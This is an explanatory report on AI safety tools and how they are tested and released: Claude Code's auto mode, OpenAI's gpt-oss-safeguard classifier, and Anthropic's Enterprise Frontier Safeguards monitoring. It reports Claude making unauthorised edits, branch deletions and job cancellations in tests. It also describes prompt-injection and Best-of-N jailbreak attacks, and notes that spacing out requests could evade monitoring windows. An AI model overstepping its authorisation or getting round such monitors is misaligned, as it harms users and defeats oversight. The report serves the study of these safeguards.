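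The test's design explains part of that figure. Claude made 93 of the changes by editing files inside the project folder, which auto mode permits without review, and 51 of those were unauthorised. The researchers had put the files that represented jobs and stored data inside that folder, and Claude edited them directly when it could not find the usual command. Many real projects keep such records elsewhere. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes that reached it, and it blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

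Ji and colleagues reasonably warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. But two of their four kinds of task, deleting old branches and cancelling jobs, closely resemble incidents in Anthropic's log that auto mode was meant to block. Auto mode missed 17 of 22 unauthorised changes in the branch tasks and 17 of 32 in the job tasks. Claude completed 29.7% of tasks safely with no checks and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of only four tasks out of 128.

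Another language model graded the actions. A person regraded 50 of them and agreed with the model on 44. None of the disagreements were about changes to unauthorised targets, which the main findings depend on. The results apply to the spring version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed.

### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode cautiously in March. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a research preview for customers on the Team plan, promised access for Enterprise and API customers within days, and recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve the feature first. In April, Zvi noted that subscribers to the individual Max plan were still waiting for access. He thought auto mode suited people who would otherwise take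 bigger risks, but not those who were already careful.

On August 7, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. It also said subscribers would no longer pay for the computing the classifier uses. People who had already chosen another default could keep it. Enterprise customers and those who used Claude through cloud platforms still had to turn auto mode on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

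Anthropic needed a stronger argument to make auto mode a default than to release it as a preview. In March, it had recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise have no checks. As a default, auto mode would also replace human review for people who had never asked to give it up. Anthropic now argued that this review had little value because users were approving 97% of permission requests.

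Most permission requests are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. According to Anthropic, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do push back when they read something closely. Anthropic also reported that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks turned off. For many customers, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode was a weak check or none.

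### Comparing auto mode with people

Anthropic's most informative test measured human review directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

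The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
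| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both sides judged the same commands, so the gap cannot come from one side having an easier set, and it is far too large to be chance. Adding human review to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943. The testers also became less attentive during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

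The testers were not working on their own code, however, and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. An engineer looking after a company's live database would probably read more carefully, though how much more is hard to say, given how readily Claude Code's real users approve requests. The study is good evidence that people become inattentive when approving a long series of commands, but it does not show that they would miss 86% of dangerous commands in their own projects.

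The 89% figure also has limits. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas judging the overeager actions in the staff data, and even more so the requests that Ji and colleagues wrote, depended on knowing what the user had meant. Anthropic reports no false positive rate from this study either, and a tool that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Ratings of 7 or higher include actions such as deleting data from a live database. Actions at that level that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto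 mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

This evidence comes from customers' own work, unlike the tester study's, but it is weaker evidence about cause because users chose which mode to work in. The two groups may have differed in skill, kind of project, or how much they let Claude do.

Another difficulty is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Assuming the safety systems flag every harmful session, the rate of serious harm among all sessions is the share flagged multiplied by the share of flagged sessions that contain serious harm. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher overall rate of harm, despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and include more actions. Anthropic does not publish how often it flagged each kind, so the comparison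 supports its case but does not settle it.

### What the outside testers found

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests for the August decision. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks and recommended improvements. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

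Auto mode now caught about half of those unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Across all attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is more valuable, because a developer can always patch the cases it has been shown. If auto mode had initially missed 12% of the unseen attacks as well, it would afterwards have missed about 7.8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). That is close enough to the combined figure to suggest that the improvement was real.

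All these rates come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives none and describes the project as a pilot to develop the method. Apollo sells a monitoring tool for AI agents and wanted more work of this kind from developers, so it had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with its client. Its account still raises problems that a lower miss rate would not resolve, such as what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that lasts hours or days. Auto mode got a similar question wrong in most of the misses Anthropic examined.

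The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen beforehand. It tried each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Auto mode can take little of the credit. With the permission checks turned off, the attacks succeeded against the same models only 0.09% of the time on average, which works out at two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted these attacks almost completely by themselves, and so left auto mode hardly anything to stop. The effect of a permission check is easier to detect in the results for OpenAI's Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. (OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.)

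The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the upper 95% limit on the rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/720), or about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario are likely to have similar results. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to those tested.

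Willison (2026) said he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks that got past auto mode with Opus 5. According to Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, they worked in three of five, three of five and four of five runs. Rehberger cautioned that these were small samples. He was also looking for an attack that worked, so his figures do not estimate how often attacks succeed in general. They do show that the 720 failures did not guarantee safety against an attacker who tries something new. Willison (2026) reported that in a few runs, auto mode even prevented Claude from stopping the harm once it had noticed the problem. He advised running agents in a sandbox wherever an attacker might reach them.

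### The October extension and later changes

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it had used the August findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data applied specifically to Claude Code. The apps have different users and tasks, so the data are indirect evidence of how well auto mode works there.

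By late November, auto mode was also the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, including Enterprise. One exception is that sessions still start with manual approval at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data.

Anthropic has also changed what auto mode allows. At launch, the default rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. The current rules permit it, though the classifier still checks what the push contains. Other rules have become stricter or more detailed. The classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 and receives more information, including the project's standing instructions to Claude. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it is also told whether there is any. The 0.4% and 17% figures from the staff tests therefore apply to an older model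 that had different rules and less information.

Anthropic still advises customers to review sensitive operations themselves. Some customers also add their own protections. Gusto, one of the companies in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a controlled gateway that limits their permissions before auto mode makes any decision.

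## How did OpenAI's internal content classifier become a public model?

Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal content classifier, judges material such as a chatbot's answer or a generated video, whereas Claude Code's auto mode judges an agent's actions. OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner behind its products, mainly to stop misuse by the public. In October 2025 the company published two models, together called gpt-oss-safeguard, that use the same method. It did not publish Safety Reasoner itself, which scored higher on OpenAI's main test.

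Both differ from OpenAI's 2022 moderation service, whose classifier learned its rules from examples.

### Learning a policy from examples

In August 2022, OpenAI gave developers free access to a classifier that detects text that is sexual, hateful or violent, or that promotes self-harm. Developers could use it only on material from OpenAI's models, according to *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

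In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), the same team describes how it built the classifier. The researchers defined categories of undesired content, annotators labelled samples of text, and the model learned to score new text in eight categories. Because the model learned only from these labels, it sometimes relied on the wrong feature. Of 21 training examples that contained the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, and the model began to treat the phrase itself as hateful. It also gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

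Harmful examples were also hard to find. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that the team sampled involved self-harm, so annotators would have had to read about 2,500 random prompts to find one. The team therefore used the current version of the classifier to pick prompts that it rated as likely to be harmful or could not classify confidently. About 40% of the samples chosen this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

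Data from OpenAI's own products improved the classifier so much that a company without such data could hardly have built the same one. Markov and colleagues measured performance on real traffic with a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall across all thresholds for flagging content. For hateful content, a model trained on public data scored 0.417. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled samples from OpenAI's products raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the scores at the same three stages were 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621.

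However, outsiders could not repeat the most relevant test because OpenAI did not release the test data that came from its products. It withheld that data for privacy and legal reasons, and instead published a dataset drawn from public and model-generated text.

### Reading the policy instead

When a company revises its content policy, its staff have to relabel examples and retrain any classifier that learned from them, which is slow. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early alternative. Experts wrote a policy and labelled a small set of examples. GPT-4 then read the policy and labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasoning and clarified the policy, repeating the process until they were satisfied. OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

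GPT-4 was a general-purpose model, whereas OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner specifically to apply policies. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when the label it gave content under a policy matched the judgment of human experts. The training still depended on people's labels, but the model learned from them how to get from a policy's wording to a decision, and could then do the same with policies it had not seen.

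OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the nonprofit ROOST, recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and safe content, and a few borderline examples. Suppose a video game forum has a policy on cheating and someone posts "Wallglass still works after Tuesday's patch", where Wallglass is a cheating program made up for this example.

| | Original policy | Revised policy |
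|---|---|---|
| Violates (1) | Sharing cheating software or links to it | Sharing cheating software or links to it, or telling people that a particular cheat still works |
| Safe (0) | All other discussion of cheating | All other discussion of cheating |
| Correct label for the post | 0 | 1 |

The forum only has to edit the policy text it sends with each post. The model's weights stay the same. A traditional classifier trained under the original policy would keep letting such posts through until the forum retrained it. The new model may still misapply the revised policy, so the forum would be wise to test it on some posts that moderators have already labelled.

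### Safety Reasoner behind fast filters

Reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power, so OpenAI does not do it for all content. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers like those in the moderation service first flag content on sensitive topics, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they flag. In some cases it runs in parallel, so users don't have to wait but OpenAI can still intervene. For images and Sora 2 videos, it checks the output in steps during generation.

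OpenAI's July 2025 safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, covers an agent that browses the web and uses other tools, and gives error rates for a system of this kind. OpenAI later named Safety Reasoner as part of the product's safeguards. A fast filter checked users' messages, calls to outside tools, and the agent's answers for biology-related content. A reasoning model then classified whether the content fell into a dangerous category, such as help with weapons.

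| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter: is this about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model: is this dangerous? | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The filter limits what the system can catch, because the reasoning model never receives the biology content that the filter misses. OpenAI therefore set the filter to find at least 95% of biology content, even though this means it also passes on a good deal of unrelated material.

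The two recall figures can't be multiplied to get an overall detection rate because they come from different tests. OpenAI tested the filter on material resembling ordinary traffic, and the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version. The reasoning model probably does better on ordinary dangerous requests. On the hard cases, about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI knowingly tolerated these false alarms to catch more dangerous requests.

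Safety Reasoner also affects how OpenAI launches new models. The company often starts with strict policies and a lot of computing power for checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns the real risks. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute, according to OpenAI, which gave no average.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on October 29, 2025, as a research preview. The models come in two sizes, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. OpenAI made them by further training its existing open gpt-oss models, and published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use and modification. The larger model runs on a single H100, a data-centre chip.

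ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) worked with OpenAI for months before the release. It helped identify what developers needed, tested the model and wrote documentation. ROOST was not a disinterested tester. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox had formed the $27 million nonprofit that February. Discord was also among the early testers.

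The two organisations described the release differently. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* called it "one of the core components of OpenAI's safety stack" and said it was already used in important products. OpenAI called it an open-weight implementation of its internal approach. OpenAI's wording is more accurate. Its technical report lists the internal Safety Reasoner separately, with different scores. The published models handle only text, while Safety Reasoner also checks images and video.

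OpenAI published the technical report and the user guide along with the weights. Anyone who runs the models can also read the reasoning behind each decision. OpenAI did not release Safety Reasoner, the internal test set, or most of the policies it applies to its own products. In March 2026, it published six ready-to-use policies for the models to help protect teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and violent roleplay. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that these policies "do not reflect the full extent" of its internal policies or safeguards.

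### The results in the technical report

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three classification tests. In the first, an internal test, each model received several policies at once and had to label an item correctly under all of them. The second used the dataset OpenAI published in 2022. The third used ToxicChat, a public benchmark built from people's messages to an open-source chatbot. Results on the two public sets are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

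| Model | Internal test: all policies correct | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The model could score 46.3% even if most of its individual decisions were right. For example, if it applied each of five policies correctly in 86% of cases, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right 0.86⁵, or 47%, of the time. The technical report omits the number of policies, so readers cannot work out the accuracy for a single one. It also omits the number of test items, so it is hard to judge whether the 3.1-point lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

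The extra training appears to have helped most on OpenAI's own test, where the larger model scored 13.8 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, compared with about 2.5 points higher on the public sets. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained the models on policies similar to those in its internal test. But small improvements on each policy also produce a larger overall gain when every label has to be right. In the five-policy example, an increase from 80% to 86% per policy would produce most of the 13.8 points.

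The smaller model did almost as well as the larger one, and slightly better on ToxicChat. It is probably the better choice for many platforms, since it is faster and needs less hardware.

OpenAI says the models have two main limits. First, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, so a platform with a serious and stable problem may do better to build one. Second, the models are too slow and costly to run on everything a large platform publishes, so OpenAI recommends screening content with fast filters first. OpenAI also notes in its user guide that accuracy falls somewhat when a prompt includes several policies, and suggests keeping a policy to roughly 400 to 600 tokens.

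OpenAI did not train the models' reasoning directly, and it warns that the reasoning may contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. Moderators should therefore check even plausible explanations against the policy.

### Harder tests by outsiders

Real policies often contain exceptions, and *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle them. The researchers, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used other AI models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules. The hardest expressed similar rules through invented concepts, so that a model could not rely on its existing knowledge of safety. Each model had to list exactly the rules that a conversation broke.

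| | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

The published model almost never got the complete answer right when rules depended on each other. It did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context. So it can apply many of these rules individually but has trouble combining them. A platform could divide up its policy this way, but it would need to run the model dozens of times on each conversation, and someone would have to work out which exceptions belong with which rule.

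This test is severe because an average conversation broke about six rules, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. A platform that only has to decide whether to remove a post could often get the right result from an imperfect list of broken rules. Many of the policies were also much longer than OpenAI recommends. Still, large platforms have long policies full of exceptions, and they should not assume that pasting one in will produce reliable decisions.

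Being able to take a custom policy is still valuable. *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work, gave the 20b model a policy written for the purpose, and the model detected 50.5% of the instructions. Qwen3Guard, a leading classifier whose fixed categories were not designed for this setting, detected 10.9%. The 20b model missed about half of the instructions, which is too many for it to be an agent's only protection.

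### The dispute over publishing the weights

A week after the release, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* that researchers disagreed about whether publishing a classifier's weights makes anyone safer. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the research institute Mila, said publishing the weights would help attackers as well as defenders. Someone with the weights can run the classifier on their own computer and have software try hundreds of thousands of prompts until one gets through. No company can notice these attempts or ban the account behind them. Attacks developed on open models also sometimes work on closed ones.

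A company that adopts the classifier could then believe it is better protected than it is. OpenAI's results partly support this concern. OpenAI advises developers in its user guide to put their policy in the system message, which is supposed to have priority, and the content to be checked in the user message. For its technical report, it tested what happens when the two conflict. In one test, the user message was designed to make the model print a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The 120b model resisted 72.8% of the time and the 20b model 51.2%, and each did worse than the gpt-oss model it came from.

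OpenAI considers this less important because it does not recommend the models for chatting with the public. That reasoning is weak, because a moderation system reads posts written by the public, and an attacker can put instructions to the classifier in a post. However, the test involved chat rather than classification, so the percentages may be different for classification.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued for publishing the classifier because determined attackers will succeed anyway, and a free classifier can still stop less determined people. His group had recently found, by accident, a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected publication to cause some short-term harm but strengthen defences in the long run, because more researchers could find and repair weaknesses.

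Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different users. A small forum that had no classifier before is probably better off with this one, even if a skilled attacker can defeat it. A company that relies on it to stop dangerous instructions faces more serious attackers and needs other safeguards as well. OpenAI takes less risk than users of the published model do, because its own products run a different model under policies that attackers cannot read, and it can ban accounts. Nolan's article describes no attack that used the published weights, so the harm Krueger warned of was still a prediction.

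Publishing the models has already helped outsiders inspect them. Zhang and colleagues could measure the published models' trouble with exceptions, but only OpenAI can test whether Safety Reasoner, its internal model, has the same weakness.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised another objection when he warned that industry might adopt one company's view of safety. Letting each user write a policy answers much of this, but perhaps not all, because OpenAI's experts supplied the judgments behind the method. The SafePyramid results also suggest that this approach has limits. Even with one rule at a time, the 120b model's score fell from 42.3% to 8.0% when the rules used unfamiliar concepts. GPT-5.5 showed a similar drop, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's classifier. Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*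 that a written policy cannot fully control a language model's behaviour. A community that writes its own rules may therefore still get some decisions that reflect the model's training instead.

### Use since the release

Publicly visible use has mostly been testing and prototyping. ROOST, OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face organised a hackathon in San Francisco in December 2025, which 75 people attended. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes some of the projects. One team asked the model about controversial statements without giving it a policy, to identify its existing preferences. Others tried policies in languages other than English or built an assistant for handling users' appeals.

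The organisers counted more than 40,000 downloads a month at the time. In August 2026, Hugging Face's page for the 120b model showed 5,595 downloads in the previous month. The earlier figure may include the smaller 20b model, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean interest had fallen. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and run it on millions of posts, and a researcher can download it repeatedly without ever deploying it. Microsoft lists the 20b model in its Foundry catalogue, which makes it easier to obtain but doesn't show how many customers run it.

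OpenAI still offers the 2022 moderation service for free alongside the public models. It later rebuilt the service on GPT-4o and extended it to images, and its documentation shows developers how to use the service with the company's GPT-6.2 Astra model. At a child-safety hackathon in 2026, participants combined the service with gpt-oss-safeguard to detect grooming, according to Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026). The moderation service quickly sorted messages into its fixed categories, and gpt-oss-safeguard examined them more closely under a custom policy, much as Safety Reasoner works behind OpenAI's own filters.

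OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the moderation service, and warns developers that they may have to readjust rules that depend on its scores. A downloaded copy of gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, stays the same until its user replaces it, so test results for that copy remain valid. However, OpenAI cannot fix any weakness that attackers find in it.

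## How do internal safety tools become products, and who pays for them?

The way a developer releases a safety tool affects who can update it and largely determines who pays for it, who can inspect it and who can turn it off. The table compares the five usual release routes with keeping a tool in-house.

| Route | Example | Who pays | Who can inspect it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
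| Built-in feature | Claude Code's auto mode | The developer, out of what customers pay for the product | Customers can read its default rules and try it out | The user or an administrator |
| Paid service | Codex Security | The customer | Customers can test it on their own code | The customer |
| Free service | OpenAI's moderation service | The developer | Developers with access can send it test material | The customer, by no longer using it, or OpenAI |
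| Open-source or open-weight release | PyRIT, Petri, gpt-oss-safeguard | The user, in computing and staff time | Anyone | The user |
| Selected partners | Aardvark before its wider release | Mostly the developer, with some of the partners' staff time | The partners, on the developer's terms | The developer or the partner |
| No release | Safety Reasoner | The developer | Only the developer and anyone it invites | Only the developer |

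A product can combine these routes. OpenAI published the code of Codex Security's command-line program but runs the scanner itself, so customers can read the code for only part of the product they pay for. Who pays can also change, as when Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for auto mode's classifier.

### Testing tools and scanners

Before PyRIT, Microsoft's red team had a tool called Counterfit, which the company released in 2021 for testing older kinds of machine learning. According to Microsoft (2024), Counterfit did not suit generative models because both the technology and the ways to attack it had changed.

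Microsoft described PyRIT as "battle-tested" by its red team. This shows that the team used the toolkit before its release, but not how many weaknesses the toolkit finds or misses. OODA Loop reported that Microsoft recommended using PyRIT to help human testers, not to replace them.

Customers of the commercial Azure version can run PyRIT's tests alongside Microsoft's other safety evaluations. The toolkit itself is free, so these customers mainly get convenience. Microsoft benefits if users of the free toolkit become cloud customers.

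After using their tools internally, Anthropic gave away Petri, its auditing tool, and OpenAI kept its scanner as a service. Giving Petri away makes sense because audit results are more credible when outsiders can repeat them. Keeping the scanner as a service also makes sense because it needs a lot of computing for each customer and could help attackers find flaws to exploit.

Anthropic has kept a more powerful testing tool in-house. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, describes an automated red-teaming system that looks for ways past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses, on eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours,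 while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

A tool that defeats these classifiers so reliably would be just as useful to an attacker, which is a good reason not to release it. But outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, and Anthropic itself judged that it had met its goal.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is harder to place in the table. Anthropic does not charge for it, but customers supply the storage, and those who refuse all data retention generally cannot use Anthropic's strongest models. EFS grew out of a dispute over who should keep the records needed to detect misuse.

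Many businesses had bought zero data retention, so Anthropic could check their requests for misuse only one at a time, as they arrived. Early in 2026, Anthropic studied whether keeping data longer would improve its safeguards. Staff sent a report to the company's leaders on March 29, and a major project was under way by May.

Starting June 9, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required prompts and responses from Mythos-class models, the company's most capable, to be kept for 30 days on every platform. The rule changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Anthropic therefore used the monitoring as an in-house control before business customers could run it on their own storage. Anthropic's accounts do not describe its employees using EFS itself.

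The case for retention is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One of Anthropic's examples is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

A monitor with access to the whole series of requests can use evidence that is too weak to act on in a single request. Suppose a filter flags 1% of an ordinary user's requests as faintly suspicious, and 10% of an attacker's. (These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that requests are independent.) In a run of 100 requests, about 94% of attackers would have six or more flagged, compared with about 0.05% of ordinary users.

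That calculation needs only a count, not the text of the requests. The text matters later, when someone has to decide whether the six suspicious requests were part of an attack or just an unusual project. Customers mainly objected to Anthropic being the one to keep and read it.

### What customers objected to

By default, no one at Anthropic could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as when automated systems flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

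These protections did not satisfy many regulated businesses. Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that for every new "trusted data vendor", these businesses must notify clients, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage. Other rules limit who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), customers accepted the review but objected to who would carry it out.

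The arrangements were different on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several companies' models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS kept the data and its own staff might review flagged traffic. That could still be a problem for customers who had chosen Bedrock for its data protection. InfoQ (2026) also reported that AWS withdrew both new models three days after launch, at Anthropic's request, because of a US export control directive. Teams that had already turned on data sharing for their whole account then had to restore the stricter default themselves.

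Anthropic had acknowledged in a report that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Business Standard.

On September 1, Anthropic announced EFS, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define what a globally important bank would need.

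In the meantime, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although it had said these models needed 30 days of records. On Bedrock, the exemption runs until December 31, 2026. These customers may well be less likely than most to misuse a model, but stolen credentials were one of Anthropic's main worries, and attackers can steal credentials from a bank too. Anthropic apparently decided to accept this risk for a few months to keep important customers.

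### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS opened as a public beta on November 23. For a customer who uses all of it, the process has five steps:

1. The customer provides storage in its own cloud account, holds the encryption keys and decides who has access.
2. When someone uses the model, a sealed record goes to that storage. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), it can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning. Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies.
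3. Automated software scans recent records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, or an agent going beyond what its user intended.
4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. (It is unrelated to the safety cases in OpenAI's November policy.) It contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses.
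5. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, as Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, explains.

The customer keeps the data for the same 30 days. On Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

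Customers own the sealed records but cannot read them directly. One likely reason is that the records can include the model's reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. A security team that receives a list of transcript identifiers will therefore probably need its own logs of the same conversations to find out what happened.

Anthropic gets less information than it did under the June rule, but it still gets some. In September, it announced that alerts would go directly to customers. By November, Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, had said that the company would also get an alert, though without access to the related data. The company's alert matters when the customer is misusing the model. If a front company bought access to plan an attack, alerting only its own security team would achieve nothing. If Anthropic is alerted too, it can at least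 ask questions or consider suspending the account.

### Gaps in the new system

Anthropic has not disclosed how far back the scans look. Help Net Security pointed out that this makes it hard to judge what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. In the example above, an attacker who sent ten requests per scanning window instead of 100 would reach six suspicious requests in only about one window in 7,000. Anthropic has also not explained why it chose 30 days. Turow spoke of "occasional 15-minute scans", which could refer to how long each scan lasts or how often it runs.

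Separate storage also makes it harder to connect attacks on different customers. Anthropic justified retaining data partly because it needed to compare activity across accounts. When each company's conversations are encrypted with its own keys, Anthropic can compare alerts and metadata from two companies, but its staff cannot read both sets of conversations side by side. In September, Anthropic reported an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which AI agents delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If the attacker in a similar operation spread the work over several customers' accounts, each customer might hold only a small part of the evidence.

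EFS does not cover everything customers can do with the models either. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the service refuses new batch jobs under EFS and does not run agents hosted by Anthropic. Customers who use their own encryption keys with the strongest models also lose structured outputs, a feature that makes answers follow a fixed format. These limits are inconvenient, but customers will notice them. Uploaded files are riskier because Anthropic stores them under its ordinary rules and customers cannot rely on the software to block such uploads, so an employee could put a confidential file outside the protection without realising it.

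Customers' lawyers should ask about another clause in the documentation. "Even with ZDR", Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. The clause does not distinguish EFS from the older form of zero data retention, and it is hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic keeps no conversations under EFS.

Customers must accept the monitoring to use the models, unless Anthropic grants them an exception. If an organisation's settings do not meet the retention requirement, Anthropic's service rejects its requests to Fable 5. EFS customers therefore control the records but have much less say over whether they are monitored.

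### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

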